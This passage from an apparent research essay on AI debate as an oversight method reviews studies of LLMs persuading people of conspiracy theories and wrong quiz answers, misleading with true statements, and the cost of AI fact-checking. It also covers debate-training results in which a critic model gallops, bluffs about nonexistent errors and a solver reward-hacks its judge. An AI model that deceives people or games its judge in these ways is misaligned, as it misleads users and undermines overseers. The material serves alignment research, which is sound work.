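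*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026; earlier titled *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. Participants started near the middle of the belief scale, so they had roughly equal room to move in either direction. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant arguing for a falsehood. The model had permission to lie in all but the third experiment.

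| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | Share of its claims that were false when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
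| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

When the models were free to lie, truth had no consistent advantage. In the first experiment, falsehoods did slightly better, by 1.5 points. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.0 points in favour of truth to 4.0 points in favour of falsehood, so any average advantage for truth in that experiment was probably tiny. Participants also rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger and more informative than those against them. People who trusted AI more changed their views more in both directions, so choosing judges who trust AI wouldn't obviously help the honest side.

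In the first experiment, truth produced large shifts in belief more often. Of the people who heard the case against their theory, 16% moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Large shifts could matter for a debate judge who begins firmly on the wrong side, but a small shift is enough to change the verdict of a judge near the middle.

Arguing against a theory also changed what people would say in public more than arguing for it did. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory and said how likely they were to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for it, that share rose by less than nine points, and neither rise was quite statistically significant. People may be more careful when their reputation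 is at stake. Judges who had to defend their verdicts publicly might be more careful too, but participants in these experiments did not give verdicts.

A fourth model in that last experiment, GPT-5.2, usually argued against the theory even when instructed to promote it, and belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points. This is good for ordinary users but less reassuring for debate, where training rewards a debater for winning with whatever answer it has to defend, so a debater that refuses to argue for a wrong answer gets no reward.

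### Quiz answers with money at stake

The way persuasion is measured can affect whether truth looks stronger than falsehood. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people ten two-choice questions and paid them for correct answers. Some people worked alone. Others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. The people in these chats knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

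People working alone got 70.2% of answers right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the truth and fell to 55.1% when it argued for a falsehood. Deception changed accuracy by more percentage points (15.1 against 12.2), but it also had more answers to change, because only 29.8% were wrong to begin with. Truthful persuasion removed 41% of the errors, while deception removed only 22% of the correct answers.

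Odds give a third comparison, arguably the fairest, because they can be doubled or halved without reaching a limit. People working alone had odds of 2.36 to 1 of being right. Claude roughly doubled these odds, to 4.68, when it argued truthfully and roughly halved them, to 1.23, when it argued deceptively, so on this measure it was about equally good at both. DeepSeek v3, which Liu and colleagues tested in a second experiment, was better at deceiving. It multiplied the odds by 1.7 when truthful and divided them by 2.2 when deceptive.

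Greater skill didn't favour truth either. Human persuaders paid for success raised or lowered accuracy by 7.8 points, and Claude had a larger effect in both directions.

Quiz takers became harder to deceive with practice. The share following Claude towards a wrong answer fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while the share following it towards a right answer didn't fall significantly. A judge might likewise become harder to deceive during a debate after noticing early on that one of a debater's claims is false. This experience would help less in later debates, because distrusting a model doesn't help a judge choose between two copies of it.

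### More claims, less accuracy

The conspiracy and quiz experiments used models largely as their developers had released them, but debate would train models to win. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about what happens when researchers optimise a model to persuade with no opponent present. In the study, 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues in conversations with 76,977 British adults, and the researchers then checked 466,769 of the models' claims.

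The number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than any rhetorical technique did. Instructing a model to fill the conversation with facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. The same instruction also made the strongest models less accurate. Under it, 62% of claims by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions.

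Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, and used it to choose among at least a dozen candidate replies at every turn. On open-source models, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Like debate training, the method selects whatever persuades the listener.

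The falsehoods may have been a by-product of pressure to produce many claims, which could leave a model without enough accurate ones. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more inaccurate claims but didn't become more persuasive. This fits the table above, where Claude Opus 4.6 used the fewest falsehoods of the three newer models and increased belief the most, though three models are too few to show a pattern.

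In the most persuasive settings, models made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in the average setting. Without an opponent, making this many inaccurate claims works much like a Gish gallop, but under the single-flaw rule it would give an opponent six or seven chances to win.

Most political questions have no correct answer, so this study measured the accuracy of the supporting claims rather than of the conclusions. It can't show whether true conclusions are easier to argue for than false ones.

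### Debaters that argue for what they believe

A model might also lie less convincingly than it tells the truth. But *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) points out that a debater that believes its wrong answer isn't lying, and may argue for it as well as an honest opponent would.

Researchers asked four models 300 questions without an objective answer, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a personal trainer should claim more certifications than they have. They treated an answer as a model's belief if the model kept giving it when they repeated or reworded the question. The models then debated each other on the 145 questions to which all four gave consistent answers, arguing for both positions, with a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as judge.

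All four were more persuasive when defending their own beliefs, which Carro and colleagues take as support for debate's central claim. A simpler explanation is that the judge already agreed with those beliefs, since it probably shared many of the debaters' moral views. When both debaters spoke at the same time, an average of 84.5% of the judge's verdicts on a question favoured the same position, whoever argued for it.

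In a second test, Carro and colleagues showed GPT-5 pairs of arguments by the same model, one for that model's belief and one against it, without revealing which was which. GPT-5 tended to rate the arguments against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also cited more evidence and attacked the opponent more. These results fit poorly with the idea that models are bad at defending what they don't believe.

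When a description of the judge suggested that it would disagree with the models' beliefs, the models often chose to defend the judge's side, which seemed more likely to win. Without such a description, they rarely argued against their beliefs.

If sincerity does help a debater persuade, then when two copies of a model share the same beliefs, the copy that has to argue against them is at a disadvantage. That copy is the dishonest debater when the model believes the correct answer, but the honest one when the model is mistaken, so debate becomes less useful on exactly the questions the model gets wrong. Training could also gradually remove the disadvantage. Carro and colleagues note that lying takes people less effort with practice, though they are unsure whether anything similar holds for AI.

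### Misleading with true statements

Much of what persuaded people to believe conspiracy theories was accurate. Even with its safeguards removed, GPT-4o made false claims only about a quarter of the time when promoting a theory. In the most accurate quarter of those conversations, belief still rose by 10.7 points. Telling the model to use only accurate claims reduced its effect by roughly two-thirds, partly because in about 15% of conversations it stopped promoting the theory and often argued against it. In conversations where it kept promoting the theory, it had 64% of the standard model's effect.

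Costello and colleagues call it paltering to create a false impression with true statements. Paltering also happens outside AI. Allen, Watts and Rand estimated in 2024 that accurate but misleading stories did more to discourage vaccination among Facebook users than the stories fact-checkers had flagged as false, mainly because far more people saw them. One widely read headline reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a COVID vaccination. This was true but didn't establish that the vaccine had killed him.

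Paltering, or misleading with true statements, gives an opponent less to refute. In the conspiracy experiments, models made about 12 or 13 checkable claims per conversation. If false claims were spread evenly, about 98% of the conversations promoting a theory in the first experiment would contain at least one. Among those in which the model was supposed to be accurate, only about half would, and an opponent would have no false statement to refute in the other half.

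The usual reply is that Irving and colleagues' single-flaw rule also covers misleading statements, so the opponent can win by supplying the missing context. This is easy for the headline about the doctor's death. If ten million people get a vaccine, and one in a thousand of them would die in an ordinary year, about 380 would die within two weeks of vaccination by coincidence. An opponent could explain this in two sentences, which would make the headline much less persuasive.

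But every true statement leaves something out, so a dishonest debater can accuse an honest opponent of misleading the judge. The judge needs to tell harmful omissions from harmless ones. One possible test is how much the omitted fact would change the statement's support for the answer. By that test, a debater could leave out the doctor's middle name but not the number of coincidental deaths. The test is harder to apply when a debater leaves out many facts that each matter little alone.

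Steering the judge on a side issue, as in the debates that Holland and colleagues study, is even harder to punish. Suppose a bridge is unsafe, and two debaters argue over whether it is. The debater arguing that it's unsafe could choose evidence that also suggests the owners neglected maintenance, a question the judge never set out to settle. The opponent can't win by showing that the bridge is safe, and all the evidence could be true.

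They propose letting the opponent challenge a pattern of errors as well as a single report. The debater reports how likely people are to judge something a certain way, and the opponent can contest the average error over the last *N* of these reports. The average error needed for a successful challenge shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*. If a single report has to be off by ten percentage points, an average over 100 reports has to be off by only one.

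Holland and colleagues prove that a debater whose reports have a large enough persistent slant wins at most one time in 150, while a debater who reports without slant on a true claim wins at least three times in five. The judge has to check the whole series of reports, however, and needs a human benchmark for each one. The rule also catches only errors that consistently lean the same way. In the bridge debate, there would be no agreed figure for how much evidence about maintenance is too much.

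### What changes when someone can reply

In all the one-sided experiments, the listener had to notice what was wrong without help. The central claim is about what happens when an opponent replies, so it could hold even if lies and truths are equally persuasive when nobody answers them. A lie that persuades people when unopposed might be a poor choice in a debate if one question would expose it.

The quiz results show how much debate would have to rely on replies. If a judge heard Claude's cases for the right and wrong answers, and each changed the odds as much as it did alone, the two would nearly cancel out. Accuracy would be about 71%, compared with 70.2% without persuasion. With DeepSeek, it would be about 70%, below the 75.3% that people achieved on their own. Judges in two of the experiments with human judges improved by seven to ten points after a debate, which suggests that hearing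 the sides answer each other helps, but those experiments didn't include a version without replies.

An opponent may also change what training selects for. Hackenburg and colleagues found that optimising a lone persuader made it less accurate. But according to Carro and colleagues, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* found that optimising debaters for persuasiveness helped judges reach more accurate conclusions.

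In the conspiracy experiments, the closest thing to a reply was a correction at the end. Participants who had heard a case for a theory learned that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation then rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. This seems at first to contradict the studies in which false claims kept some influence after correction.

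But people who heard only the case against their theory ended 12.1 points below where they started, so those who had heard the falsehood first still believed the theory about six points more after the correction. With the standard GPT-4o, the gap was nearly ten points. Part of the gap may be because the correction focused on particular false claims, while the other group heard a full case against the theory.

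The correction also had advantages that an honest debater wouldn't have. It came last, and the researchers admitted to participants that the first AI had been misleading. To test whether people keep believing true claims after a rebuttal more often than false ones, researchers would also need to follow the truthful conversations with an equally confident false rebuttal, without telling participants which AI to believe.

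## Does AI make refutation cheap?

Brandolini's principle describes human effort, but in an AI debate machines write both the claim and the refutation, so the effort on each side is mostly computation.

### The price of a machine's fact-check

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the costs of writing and checking fake news in *VEX-Bench*. They asked seven AI models for false or misleading articles on subjects such as health and finance, then had an AI agent check the articles by searching the web. The average article cost 1.45 US cents to write and 17.86 cents to check, about 12 times as much.

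How far this supports Brandolini's tenfold ratio depends heavily on which model writes the articles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked every article, but the cost of writing one ranged from 0.13 cents with Grok 4.1 Fast to 4.34 cents with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Checking cost 169 times as much as writing for the cheapest writer and 3.6 times as much for the most expensive.

Debaters are usually copies of one model, so the closest comparison is with articles by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the checker's predecessor. These cost 1.38 cents to write and 17.89 cents to check. Nearly two-thirds of the checking cost was for web searches, which a debater wouldn't need if it could already identify the errors. Without the searches, checking cost 4.6 times as much as writing. The checker also examined whole articles, whereas an opponent under the single-flaw rule could stop at the first clear falsehood.

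Single claims are cheaper to check. *ClaimCheck* (2025) puts the cost at about $1 per 100 claims for a system built on small models, and $3 for GPT-4o with web search. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* assumes that a person needs 20 minutes to two hours to research and write one short correction, or $18 to $110 at an editor's hourly rate. Even the 18-cent check of a whole article costs about 1% of the low estimate.

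AI has therefore made refutation much cheaper, but it has also made nonsense cheaper to produce, so the ratio of their costs may not have improved. For debate, the absolute cost of refutation probably matters more than the ratio. A million checks at 18 cents each would cost about $180,000, which a leading AI company could easily afford, even though the lies would have cost only $15,000 to produce.

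### Cheap checks that are wrong

High accuracy is harder to achieve. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) gave AI agents guidance based on the skills of human fact-checkers and let them search the open web. The best of three models went from 56.4% to 62.9% accuracy, and the weakest from 39.7% to 46.7%. Stronger models now exist, so these scores probably understate what AI can do. But *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests AI tools for verifying citations, found that letting a model work through several steps with tools cost two to five times more than querying it once, without a proportional gain.

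Some claims are hard to check however much effort goes into it. Huang and colleagues found that some of the false articles cited real institutions for claims that their agent couldn't settle without an expert or non-public data. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested 15 models and concluded that reasoning and web search weren't enough and that the models needed evidence someone had already selected. A debate can supply such evidence, as the COVID-19 experiment did with its reference material, but someone has to collect it first.

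An incorrect fact-check can also mislead people. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026), 705 Americans rated headlines before and after discussing them with a chatbot. They generally trusted false headlines less and true ones more afterward, but they changed their minds even when the chatbot's check was incorrect or inconclusive. A dishonest debater could exploit this by presenting a false objection as a fact-check.

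### When people still have to approve each correction

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems write Community Notes, while human volunteers still rate the notes to decide which ones appear. This is a fairly good test of what happens when refutations become easy to write but still take human effort to judge.

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the number of notes reaching the public each day rose by 86% in about a year. In June 2026, a single AI writer produced 52% of the notes that raters found helpful, while using only 22% of the ratings. When it and another writer both proposed notes on a post, its note came first 60% of the time.

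The AI notes also seem to be at least as good as human ones. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) compared 1,614 notes by their own AI writer with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters on the political left, right and centre all found the AI notes more helpful on average. Among raters who criticised a note, 24% called the AI notes incorrect and 23% called the human notes incorrect, but 37% said the AI note wasn't needed, compared with 26% for human notes. Often the AI had corrected a joke or an opinion as if it were a factual claim.

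Approving a note takes much more effort than writing one. According to R Street Institute, 71.5% of AI notes had no verdict, either because too few people had rated them or because their support came from only one political side. When notes did get a verdict, it typically took about six hours. Volunteers gave about 304 ratings for every AI note published and 908 for every human one. If each rating takes a minute and a half, as the institute assumes, each published AI note used 7.6 hours of volunteer time. At the institute's assumed wage of $15 an hour, that time would cost $114, while a machine could probably research and write the note for cents.

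An AI debate doesn't need hundreds of human readers, but even one human judge would cost far more than running the debaters, so AI models would do most of the judging.

### A critic that is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested AI critics on 976 programming-contest problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring the rule that turns one grid into another. A strong model proposed an answer, and a second copy of it, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In consultancy, the proposer defended its own answer without a critic.

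*When does debate help a weak judge?*, an updated account of the same research by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, gives the scores below. Each is a macro-F1 score, the average of one score for how well the judge identified right answers and another for how well it identified wrong ones. A judge that approved every answer would therefore score only 38 out of 100 in the Opus pairing, despite being right 61% of the time.

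| Debaters | Judge | Task | Consultancy | Debate | Debate without rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 76.6 | 90.6 | 89.6 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61.5 | 77.3 | 76.1 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 69.2 | 83.3 | 84.6 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 77.7 | 79.1 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 74.1 | 73.9 | 75.2 |

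Debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points in three pairings and made no reliable difference in the other two. The larger Qwen pairing's gain is less secure, because it fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. In all three successful pairings, judges approved fewer wrong answers, by 7 to 10 percentage points, without rejecting many more right ones.

When debate helped on these tasks, the critic's first message was usually enough for the refutation. In the three pairings that improved, removing the rebuttals left between 94% and 99% of verdicts unchanged.

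The models were also better at checking answers than at finding them. They solved 60% to 74% of problems but judged 76% to 91% of answers correctly, although a yes-or-no verdict is easier to guess. Brandolini compared refuting nonsense with producing nonsense, not with producing a correct answer, so these results don't contradict him.

A judge's skill at checking didn't guarantee that the critic would help. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. When the smaller gpt-oss model reached a correct verdict, it had done its own checking 82% of the time under consultancy but only 31% in debate. The two unsuccessful pairings lacked both a better critic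 and a judge that reliably checked the criticism, so it is unclear whether debate could work with only one of these.

Even the successful judges may have relied on the critic more than they checked it. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it got right, was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Critics presumably make more mistakes on harder problems, which explains some of the gap, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge mostly accepted what the critic said without checking it. The published checking rates can't rule this out, because they cover only verdicts that turned out correct.

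The update also added three pairings on maths problems, and in two of them the judge scored higher with debate than with consultancy. In one of those two, gpt-oss, the judge scored 68.2 with consultancy, 74.6 with debate, and 75.0 when it read the solution with no further argument. Debate therefore mainly avoided the harm done by consultancy's one-sided defence.

One reader objected that this setup helped a grader but wasn't adversarial debate, because the critic was free to agree with the proposer. These experiments show that a capable critic can often refute a wrong answer with little effort when it has no incentive to attack a right one, but a debater trained to win has that incentive.

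### A critic trained to win

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, trained a model in both roles on competition maths problems. There were three versions of the game:

- With one turn, Alice solves the problem and a weaker AI judge decides whether her final answer is right.
- With two turns, Bob, a copy of the same model, criticises the solution before the judge decides.
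- With three turns, Alice also replies to Bob.

The judge votes eight times. Alice's reward is the share of votes she wins, and Bob's is the rest. Training changed the debaters but not the judge, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

With one turn, Alice won more and more of the judge's votes, but her accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell because she had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking. With Bob in the game, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the one-turn peak and that model.

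The gain of two percentage points is small, but the stability matters more, because nobody can tell when to stop training without the correct answers. The judge's verdicts also tracked the truth for much longer with two turns than with one, where they became steadily less reliable.

The third turn, a rebuttal, helped only when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge's verdicts were most reliable with three turns and least reliable with one. With three turns, it was nearly as accurate as the normal judge was with two. The rebuttal didn't help the normal judge, much as in the critic experiments. A rebuttal is probably worth adding mainly when the judge can't check the criticism alone.

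The researchers tested the central claim more directly in some runs by instructing Alice to give wrong answers. Her accuracy started much lower, but training raised it to about the same peak as before. They think this happened because solving the problem was an easier way to win than misleading the judge. This is encouraging, but accuracy also rose without Bob, and in those runs Alice later learned to exploit the judge.

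Bob's own behaviour was worse. He was usually instructed to confirm correct solutions, but he received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected one, and late in training he rarely conceded. In early experiments with no length limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques, their length swayed the judge, and he won almost every debate. This resembles a Gish gallop. With the weakened judge, he also often bluffed about errors that weren't there.

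The researchers tolerate some of this because they keep only Alice's first answer after training. In a post of the same name, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. They accept that he may lie if Alice still learns to give correct answers. The 2018 proposal had hoped that both debaters would be honest.

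Debate training also shifts the work of refutation to the developer, who runs Bob's critiques during training so that users can get Alice's answers without needing a debate. That work is considerable, because debate took longer to reach its best accuracy. The researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions.

More elaborate rules may not prevent exploitation either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained agents to play prover-estimator games, which are designed to defeat obfuscated arguments. The agents exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into play that conveyed no useful information. Even when honest play is proven to be an equilibrium, ordinary training may not find it.

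### What a word limit costs

To keep Bob from taking over, the Google DeepMind team limited his critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. All three limits gave similar accuracy, although with 150 words he became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. Fifty words of criticism were enough to get most of debate's benefit, even though Alice's solutions had no limit. Refuting a claim could therefore take fewer words than making it.

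Criticism can be short in competition maths because the critic can name a faulty step and a competent judge can check it. Other errors, such as the ambiguous "iceberg" in the physics debates, need more explanation.

If explaining a subtle flaw takes 300 words and making a false objection takes 40, a 150-word limit leaves room for three false objections but not for the explanation. A 300-word limit leaves room for the explanation, but also for seven false objections or a lot of padding. The researchers acknowledge this problem and call for rules that prevent exploitation without restricting what a critic can explain.

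In another experiment, the researchers kept Alice fixed and used the correct answers to train Bob. He learned to classify her solutions as right or wrong when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The second task included defending correct solutions as well as attacking wrong ones, and the judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for Bob to learn from or too hard to change. The researchers conclude that persuading a judge of the truth is considerably harder than pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's blind spots.

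Part of the difficulty is that the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, not whether the reasoning was sound. A solution can contain a real mistake and still reach the right number, so after Bob exposes a mistake, the judge may have to solve the whole problem to find out whether it matters, which a weak judge often can't do. The single-flaw rule would spare the judge that work, but Alice would lose some debates in which her answer was right.
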